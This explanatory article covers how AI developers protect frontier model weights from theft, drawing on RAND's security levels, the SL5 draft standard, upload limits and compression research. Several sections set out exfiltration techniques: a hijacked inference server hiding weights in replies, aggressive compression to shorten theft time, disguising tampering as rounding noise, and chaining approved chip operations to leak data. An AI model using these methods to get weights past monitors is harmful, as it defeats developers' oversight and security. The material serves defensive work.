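# Secure model APIs and the protection of frontier AI model weights against theft

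## What model weights are and who might steal them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they encode nearly everything the model can do. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough hardware can run or alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their most capable models (frontier models) secret and sell access to the models instead. Weight security is the work of preventing theft of these files. It covers both the storage and the interfaces through which people and programs reach a model, because every such interface has a path to the weights.

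A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. To produce an answer, the computer runs the question's tokens through the weights, gets a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and the processors need access to the weights throughout. Customers send and receive text through an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines that the provider controls. A model available only this way has closed weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its model Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 is an open-weight model.

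### Why a stolen copy is worse than a misused account

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer has a chance to notice and act. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model whose weights people hold are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights. A thief can remove the model's safety constraints and use it without anyone else seeing the prompts, and the developer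 can't recall the copy.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of the training, data and research behind them, and pays only for inference, which is running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American nonprofit research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The only other thing a thief needs is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and RAND thought that a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

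People use "stealing a model" to mean different things, which require different defences. Theft of the weights means copying the files out of the systems meant to hold them, which security researchers call weight exfiltration.

A rival can copy a closed model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method, known as distillation, produces a model with similar abilities but different weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI later linked individuals at Moonshot AI to a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the operators did not break its encryption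 or compromise a database, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

An accepted user can misuse a model without copying its weights, for example by using an ordinary account to get help with something harmful. Perfect security for the weight files would prevent neither this misuse nor distillation. RAND defined its scope a little differently. It counted distillation as a way to steal a model, because the result can be functionally equivalent to the weights, but excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs.

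### RAND's attack vectors, attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and searched public sources for attacks that had worked in practice. They came up with 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could carry an attacker towards the weights, in nine categories:

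- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a flaw in software;
- compromising existing credentials, such as a password that an employee gives away to a convincing email;
- undermining the access control system itself, for example by breaking its encryption;
- bypassing the main security system, through a misconfigured server or a stray copy;
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation and prompts that cause a model to run an attacker's code;
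- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions;
- physical access, from a planted USB device up to an armed break-in or a military takeover;
- supply chain attacks, by way of a vendor's equipment or code;
- human intelligence: bribes, extortion, or getting an agent hired.

Some of these methods sound far-fetched, but RAND included a method only if there was evidence of real-world use, several experts said it had been used out of public view, or most of those who commented thought it was new but likely. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give its owner full remote control of a device.

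RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the class below it can. The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed in a single operation using each method against an ordinary technology company. By their estimates, eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals could therefore overlook all eight.

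The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. A system is at SL3 if it can likely stop OC3 attackers, whatever measures it uses. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it expected the level to require. A defence against a method generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method, and every level includes all the measures of the levels below.

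| Level | Attackers it should stop | A concrete attacker | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on thousands of targets at random | Multifactor authentication; logs of who had access |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | A skilled hacker working alone who gives the company a few days and moves on | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
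| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Software interfaces that make copying hard; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A state-sponsored group on a routine job | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of the weights even while in use; four independent layers |
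| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A leading intelligence service on one of the few operations its government ranks highest | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The attackers that SL3 has to stop include both disgruntled employees and well-known criminal gangs. RAND grouped them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND regarded as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

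OC4 and OC5 operations differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives them. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An OC5 operation might come from the same state, but with a dedicated team that tailors its research to a single target. RAND is also more cautious about defenses against OC5. It says that security levels one to four "can likely thwart" their corresponding attackers, but that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

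The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top two rows of the table are therefore best read as informed guesses about what those levels would require. RAND described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

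RAND's SL4 benchmark matters because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to fall short of it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that both companies were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to two people cited by the Financial Times, though Reuters could not verify the claim. SL4 calls for security staff with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI companies had started to recruit such people from US intelligence.

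### Why one open route defeats the rest

RAND gives forgotten copies as an example of a neglected route to stealing weights. Training a model produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages. A researcher might also make a temporary copy for an experiment and never delete it, or someone might set up a backup without telling the security team. A thief who finds one of these copies can bypass every measure in the table, even if they all protect the main copy. Stray copies have led to thefts of other kinds of data. Attackers got Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment, and a thief who took a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs got personal records on 17.5 million people.

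A little probability shows why strength elsewhere is no help. Suppose an attacker can try *n* independent routes, and route *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*),

which can never be lower than the largest single *pᵢ*. Take nine routes, one for each of RAND's categories, and give each a 5% chance (an invented figure). The attacker gets in about 37% of the time. If the developer then closes eight routes completely but a forgotten copy raises the ninth to 60%, the attacker's chance is 60%, and all the work on the other eight has failed to keep the total down.

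An attacker has to get through every layer of defense along a route. If two layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1% of attempts get through. Independence is a less safe assumption against stronger attackers. Capable states may hold dozens of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, and RAND warned that an attacker with 50 of them can overcome modest layering that would stop an attacker with two. This is presumably why the number of layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

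To deal with stray copies, RAND's SL2 benchmark, which comes early in its security scale, has the developer keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other controls. It requires somebody to know where everything is, which seems to be hard even for companies that care about it. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, though not weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). That autumn, red teamers, who attack systems in order to test them, used flaws in third-party software to get into Slack, the messaging service where Anthropic does much of its work. The newsletter writer thezvi called it the scariest hack of the period in *AI #192*.

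### What helps the defender and what helps the thief

Model weights are much bulkier than most secrets. Frontier models take up terabytes, and at two bytes per weight, a common format, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights. A transfer of that size takes time and stands out on a network. The research ideas behind a model can be much more compact. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study, lists 44 attack vectors against them, and some ideas can leave the company in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

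Model weights are also so large that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, because these channels carry so little data. But a side channel can carry a decryption key, which is tiny. Size is not much of an obstacle to a person in the room either, since a portable drive can hold terabytes. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore includes rules strict enough to stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out.

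The defender's other advantage is that inference traffic is predictable. The same model, given the same question and the same random seed, should choose very nearly the same tokens each time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking replies, a technique known as steganography. To hide data, the attacker has to change some of the token choices, and a defender with a trusted copy of the model can in principle check for the changes. Even without tampering, the match is never exact, because small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can occasionally alter a token, and an attacker can try to make the changes look like rounding differences.

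But the thief has one large advantage, which is that a provider cannot cut its machines off from the outside world while selling answers from them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the normal traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. In their worked example, the model is one terabyte and traffic is about a terabyte a day, so an attacker who faces no checks could get the whole model out in roughly one day.

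### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights appeared online in March 2023. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither case is much evidence of how well a determined company can guard a closed model. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* notes that Meta openly released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023.

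No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be on the public record as of December 2026, but there have been other kinds of intrusion. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model then on limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on both incidents, describes neither as a theft of weights. The group in April was able to use the model, which is worth much less to an attacker than having the weights. thezvi judged in October that most of the important hacks up to then had been the work of red teamers and well-meaning hackers, with no major damage.

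The lack of known thefts is limited evidence that states have not stolen model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND noted that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence is somewhat stronger for criminals, who would probably have demanded money by now if they had a frontier model's weights.

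## Interfaces to the weights inside the developer

Four kinds of work inside an AI company need the weights. Training software constantly reads and rewrites all of them and saves checkpoints. Engineers who fine-tune a model, or adjust it with further training, often want to write their own training code. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by looking at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Serving a model to customers or staff puts the weights on every machine that produces answers.

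Each of these jobs creates a route for theft, because a program that can read the weights can also write them somewhere else. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account can do whatever the researcher could do. Serving adds further risk, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips. During training the weights keep changing and sit on tightly controlled machines, whereas serving leaves finished copies on many chips for long periods, often in somebody else's data centre. Another customer's software on the same hardware might reach these copies, as might a device plugged into the connections between chips.

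RAND's main idea for dealing with this is that most people who use the weights do not need to read them. Much of the work inside the company could go through an interface like a public API, where staff send requests to a program that holds the weights and get back only the results.

### How the rules tighten from SL1 to SL3

At SL1, a developer encrypts the weights and limits access to relevant groups of employees. At SL2, it also requires a physical security key, which staff have to use again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds, and keeps an uneditable record of every interaction. The whole development team may still have access, and a researcher can copy the weights to another server for an experiment as long as the copy gets the same protection.

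SL3 ends both freedoms. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do no less-secure work, and researchers can't make extra copies. Even authorised staff lose direct read access. RAND offers three kinds of interface instead, and treats making a copy as a separate privilege:

| Kind of access | What the user can do | What comes out | Most people with access |
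|---|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse | Text, scores or other limited results | No figure; trusted researchers only for the training functions |
| Any code, limited output | Run any program next to the weights | A small amount of data per hour or month | 100 people, though one example allows only 50 accounts |
| Isolated network | Run any program and see everything on the spot | Whatever people can remember or write on paper | 50 people |
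| Copying | Set up a new data centre or duplicate a production model | A full copy, still under the same controls | 20 people |

Ordinary inference fits the first kind of interface easily, since the user sends text and receives tokens. Fine-tuning is harder, and RAND suggests two functions for it. The first takes an input *x*, already turned into numbers, and returns the output *h* of the model's last layer. The researcher then uses her own machine to calculate a loss *L*, which measures how far *h* is from what she wanted, and its gradient ∂*L*/∂*h*, which is how much the loss changes with each number in *h*. She sends the gradient to the second function, which works backwards through the model and returns ∂*L*/∂*x*. The weights, and presumably the adjustments to them, stay on the server.

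Certifying a function as hard to abuse requires checking that it can't leak the weights piece by piece, as well as that it doesn't copy the file. If a function returns one weight at a time, a thief can keep calling it until he has them all. RAND also rules out letting engineers run the model with any loss function they like and see the result. If the loss function's code can read the weights, an engineer could write one that returns weight number 5,000,000 as the "loss".

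Even a function that returns only results can leak the weights. Suppose a model has a single layer that computes *h* = *Wx*, where *W* is a grid of weights. Given an input with a 1 in position *j* and zeros everywhere else, the model returns exactly column *j* of *W*, so a thief can copy the whole grid with one query per column. This is far harder with real models, which have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, but the risk helps explain why RAND reserves the training functions for trusted researchers.

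RAND also wants the interface to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside code as possible, because any library could contain a flaw. This would be a big change for many AI researchers. Popular debugging and interpretability tools give the user full access to the weights, so they satisfy none of the three alternatives. RAND also doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass the strict software review it wants at SL4, because they depend on so much other code.

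Approval rules protect the interface from the people who maintain it. At least two people have to approve any update to sensitive code, and no emergency command lets one person skip the check. Permissions expire unless renewed, and no outside service gets access to the weights. Each time staff want to make full copies of the weights, they need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance.

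### One researcher's request

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know how a model's activations differ between honest and deceptive answers. RAND's SL3 measures, put together, would have her request go roughly as follows:

1. She logs in from the company's internal network with her security key. She is one of the 100 people allowed to run code next to the weights.
2. She writes a program that feeds the model 1,000 prompts, records the activations at one layer and compares the two groups. She uploads it through a connection that only carries data in.
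3. Security staff review the request before anything runs, which RAND warns may cause a significant delay.
4. The program runs on the server that holds the weights.
5. The results come back through a second connection with a strict limit on output. In RAND's example the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour. Software watches for unusual traffic, and people check a sample of what goes in and out.

How long she waits for results depends on how much of the analysis she does on the server. Suppose the layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each (invented but plausible figures). A single 1,000-token prompt then produces 20 megabytes of activations, which would take 50 hours to transfer. A four-kilobyte summary of the whole experiment would take 36 seconds. She therefore has to decide what to measure before she sees the raw data, which is awkward because researchers in her field often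 find things by exploring the data.

The third step is the least clear. Read strictly, RAND's rules require a security review of every program that can access the weights, but RAND also presents this interface as a way to support spontaneous research. A developer could review only the researcher's permission and the server's own code, and rely on the output limit to contain a bad program. That would be faster than reviewing every program, but security would depend heavily on the limit.

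A researcher who needs to explore can apply to use the isolated network, where she can run anything and look at everything. She can't bring a phone or a storage device into the room, and she leaves with only her memory and her notes. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. Searching people for hidden electronics may also get harder as devices shrink.

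### How many people should have access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted the weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The risks from authorised people combine in the same way as the risks from independent routes, which is why it helps to authorise few people. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.5% chance per year (an invented figure) of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one such event in a year is about 10% with 20 people and about 39% with 100.

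RAND argues that narrower interfaces can ease much of the trade-off between security and productivity. They reduce what any one person can steal, so the headcount matters less. Requiring a second person's approval has a similar effect. If a theft requires two of the 100 people, the chance that at least two turn disloyal in the same year is about 9%, slightly lower than the chance of at least one disloyal person among 20 who can each act alone. This probably overstates the rule's benefit, since an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may well look for a second.

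The limits in the table suggest that much of the dispute is about what counts as access. RAND allows up to 100 people to run code under an output limit but only 20 to make copies, so the people with the most dangerous privilege do number roughly in the low tens. This seems a sensible compromise, but it relies on the interface working. A supporter of the stricter cut could reply that the interface has undiscovered flaws and that 100 people would be well placed to find them.

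### Specialised hardware and the Weight Enclave

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The developer puts each copy of the weights in a protected setup, which could be a single machine or a whole data centre. Everything that passes between the setup and the outside world goes through specialised hardware. This hardware accepts simple requests for inference and, if necessary, for training, and it can also cap the rate of output. It could be a chip whose circuits the developer configures (an FPGA) or, for an interface that rarely changes, a chip with fixed circuits (an ASIC).

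An intruder who finds a flaw in an ordinary server can often make it run his own program. Using hardware that can't run arbitrary programs greatly limits what he can do with such a flaw. RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and approving it. Otherwise an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from another overnight.

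Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of isolation into a plan for a whole company in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In the plan, the outer zone, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, though encrypted lines can link its own buildings. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, isolated zones for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research that examines a model's internals all run inside an enclave.

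An enclave runs only approved software. The developer has to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. The draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and tries another. The researcher from the earlier example would write her program outside the enclave, wait for it to be tested and signed, and get back a small result. If she had made a mistake, she would have to start again.

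Ordinary research stays outside the enclaves but inside the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating its AI research, where the protected models write and run experiments. Full human review of all that code would badly slow the work, so the experiments run on confined machines with limited privileges and no direct access to the protected weights. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, a protected model could send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

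Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers too big for the enclave's output limit have to be carried on encrypted physical media, such as drives. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some multi-site training might still be possible if the sites exchanged updates once a day on physical media, but they call this speculative and list the problem as an open question.

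Even if an AI chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the computer that gives it instructions might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They propose having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or merging operations into larger blocks that the developer has verified. It is not clear that either would work for all the jobs an enclave has to support.

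The SL5 Network also has no publicly accessible parts, so a model kept there can serve the developer's staff but not its customers. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most capable models to be more valuable for internal research than for sales. Selling access to a model at SL5 would require a different design.

### A device that never releases the weights

For public services, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys this way. RAND's device would hold a model's weights and offer only inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning. The hardware would have no function for outputting the weights, and a tamperproof enclosure would protect it from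 anyone with physical access.

If the weights were held on a device that allowed access only through a few fixed operations, a careless administrator or a badly written policy could do less damage. Someone who stole the device would still have to break into it. RAND judged this approach far more robust than anything else in its 2024 report, but the device would not stop distillation or other abuse of the permitted operations.

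No one appears to have built such a device for a frontier model, and RAND knew of no implementation in 2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. A tamper-proof "secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance and was described as something still to be designed and built.

One reason is that a frontier model is far larger than a key. A large model runs across many chips, which have to exchange data quickly. The developer also has to load the weights into new devices when demand grows, and every way of loading or synchronising them could be used to extract them. RAND left these questions open, along with how to prevent a user from reconstructing the weights from inference results and gradients.

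Heat also makes AI chips harder to protect against tampering. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). An enclosure has to let that heat escape without giving an attacker a way in. The designer also has to choose what to enclose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers boundaries from a single chip to a rack or more. A larger boundary would also protect the connections between chips, but there would be more of it to defend, and a technician might have to open it more often.

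The closest existing product may be a chip from the company Taalas, which builds one model's weights permanently into the silicon. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts its speed at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of the graphics chips that usually run AI models. However, RAND notes that attackers can remove a chip's cover and reverse-engineer what is underneath, so a Taalas chip would still need tamper protection to do the job of RAND's device.

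### What developers have published

Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety policies for their frontier models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies base the protections a model requires on its capabilities. RAND found in 2024 that the early policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

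Security staff at the leading companies are at least involved in planning for stricter controls. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, for contributing to the SL5 draft. They note that the contributors they list do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers one of the four jobs, serving, in more detail. It describes running the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware disables debugging features there, so nobody can pause the program to inspect it, and produces signed proof of which code is running. The design protects the model only during inference. Training and research need their own controls, as do backups, which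 the paper leaves out of scope.

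## Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who gets past these interfaces still has to move the weights out. Unless he can walk out with a drive, he has to send about a terabyte over the network. The developer can make this very slow by putting a hard limit on how much data the machines holding the weights can send in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that because weights are so large, a low enough limit could stop an undetected thief with complete control of the servers.

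A cap on outgoing data only has to measure how much leaves. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes limits on the links between AI chips, which depend only on the amount and rate of traffic, from network taps, which usually read the content. A cap therefore still slows a thief who encrypts or disguises the weights, but it does little to protect small secrets, such as research ideas and decryption keys.

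### How long a theft takes

The time to steal a model over the network is

*T* = (*M* / *c*) / (*B* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the weights, *c* is how many times smaller the thief can make them by compression, *B* is the outbound data per day, and *s* is the share of that data the thief can use. For the earlier example of a 1 TB model (1,000 GB) and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, this gives one day if the thief doesn't compress the weights and can use all the traffic. The other rows in this table change one or more of the terms, using invented figures:

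| Situation | *M* | *c* | *B* | *s* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 1,000 GB | 1 | 1,000 GB | 100% | 1 day |
| Model ten times larger | 10,000 GB | 1 | 1,000 GB | 100% | 10 days |
| Cap of 10 GB a day | 1,000 GB | 1 | 10 GB | 100% | 100 days |
| Thief has to hide the data in replies | 1,000 GB | 1 | 1,000 GB | 1% | 100 days |
| Hidden in replies, fourfold compression | 1,000 GB | 4 | 1,000 GB | 1% | 25 days |
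| Hidden in replies, fourfold compression, 10 GB cap | 1,000 GB | 4 | 10 GB | 1% | 2,500 days |

Because the terms multiply, a cap ten times lower helps as much as a usable share ten times smaller, and a thief who compresses the weights ten times better cancels out either one. The developer controls the cap and has some influence over the usable share, for example by checking replies for hidden data, but the thief chooses the compression.

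A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice. It is also worth less to the thief, since a model that takes seven years to steal will be badly out of date.

### Software limits and hardware limits

A developer can enforce a cap in software or in hardware. Software can count data separately for each account, allow short bursts while holding the daily total down, and cut off suspicious connections. But an intruder who takes over the machine that does the counting can change the limit. In a related example from RAND, an attacker uses an employee's credentials to reset the counters that limit a customer's use of the API.

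For SL4, RAND wants the limit built into the hardware, for instance with a cable that can only carry data slowly, which a remote intruder can't change. RAND suggests limiting the total output over all network connections to roughly 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says the exact threshold needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits a second. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 20 years.

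RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is looser for a model of this size, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and paper. Several people have to approve each transfer, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

A cable is less effective at limiting theft when traffic varies, because it must have enough capacity for the peak. Suppose a service sends 1,000 GB on an average day but needs twice its average rate at its busiest hour. A cable that can handle that peak has room for another 1,000 GB over the day. If nothing inspects the traffic, a thief could use this spare capacity to send out the whole 1 TB model within a day without delaying replies to customers. A developer could reduce this risk by using software to keep the daily total close to normal and a cable to set a maximum that applies even if the software fails.

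The SL5 draft standard requires a hardware cap on all data leaving a Weight Enclave. The requirement is listed under SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control number from a US government catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft even if every attempt goes undetected. They give no figure, leaving the developer to set one based on the model's size and the expected attackers. They also want monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data, with the cap as the last line of defence.

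This control works only if the protected model is much larger than the output that needs to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the output small. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can run inside the enclave with it. Software in the enclave can combine results before sending them, or remove the "thinking" tokens that a model writes while working towards an answer. If, hypothetically, nine tenths of a model's tokens were thinking tokens, removing them would allow a cap ten times lower.

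### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing each weight in fewer bits. The chips use the compressed weights for every token, so they must be able to process them quickly. This generally limits compression to about four times if the model is to stay close to the original. A thief can compress the weights further, because he only has to unpack them once, on his own machines, and can then spend days repairing the damage with further training. This costs little compared with training a frontier model from scratch.

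Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much a thief could gain this way. They split the weights of each layer into small groups and used a clustering algorithm to build a codebook of typical groups. For each group, they stored only the number of the closest codebook entry. For example, eight 16-bit weights take up 128 bits, but the number of an entry in a 256-entry codebook takes up only eight bits, which is 16 times smaller, not counting the codebook itself. They then compressed the difference between each group and its match in the same way, for up to four rounds.

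To recover the model, they rebuild approximate weights from the codebooks and train the result on ordinary text and then on examples of instructions and answers. They tested this on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. For comparison, they used AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that people want to run. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%:

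| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Thief's method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5 uncompressed) | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5 uncompressed) | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11× | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The most striking result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 14 times compression, while with AQLM its score fell to the level of guessing. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba originally used to train the model. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

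The test score probably understates the damage, though. On ordinary web text, the recovered model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than the original. The larger model also did worse, losing five points at only five times compression, where the thief's method was no better than AQLM, and 22 points at 11 times. Brown and colleagues used a twentieth as much repair training for this model, so it isn't clear whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair.

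Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could achieve 16 to 100 times compression with minimal trade-offs, which goes beyond what these scores show. They base this partly on Llama-3-70B, a larger open-weight model from Meta. They compressed it 160 times and rebuilt weights numerically close to the originals, but did not run full tests of what the rebuilt model could do. The highest ratio for which they show a small loss on the test is 14 times, on a model about a thousand times smaller than a frontier model. Frontier models may be easier or harder to compress.

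With 14 times compression, the 1 TB model in the formula shrinks to about 71 GB. The 100-day thefts in the first table then take a week, and a theft under RAND's SL4 cap takes about 17 months instead of 20 years. RAND partly anticipated this in 2024, when it advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND was also concerned that a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

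### Modelled theft times and possible defences

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4, which they put at 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. In their scenario, the thief has taken over the servers but has to hide the weights in replies to accounts he controls. The service has 100 million daily users, 200,000 of them fake, and stolen weights can make up a tenth of the data in each reply to a fake account.

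If each user gets ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32 times compression. If each user also gets one image a day, it takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. If each user gets half an hour of voice and half an hour of video as well, even the uncompressed theft takes under four hours.

They assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief on any given day. The chance of finishing a theft undetected is then 0.999 to the power of *T*, where *T* is the number of days the theft takes. For the text-only service, this is about 0.2% without compression and 83% with 32-times compression. But that is more compression than they tested on the Qwen models, and even at 28 times the smaller model lost eight points. At 14 times, the text-only theft takes about 430 days and succeeds about 65% of the time. The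 0.1% is also a guess, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a more active thief is easier to catch.

Images and video matter so much because they give a thief more outgoing data in which to hide stolen weights. A developer can avoid much of this problem by running its image and voice generators on separate machines from the language model. The language model then sends them only text, so the cap on data leaving its machines can stay low.

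Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights are less correlated and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% harder, which barely changes how long theft takes.

Another idea was to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. For example, the attention layers multiply two grids of weights together, and the developer can alter both grids in ways that cancel out in the product. But because the product stays the same, a thief can use it to bring the pieces back into a common form. Brown and colleagues did this with little computation for one layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief somewhat.

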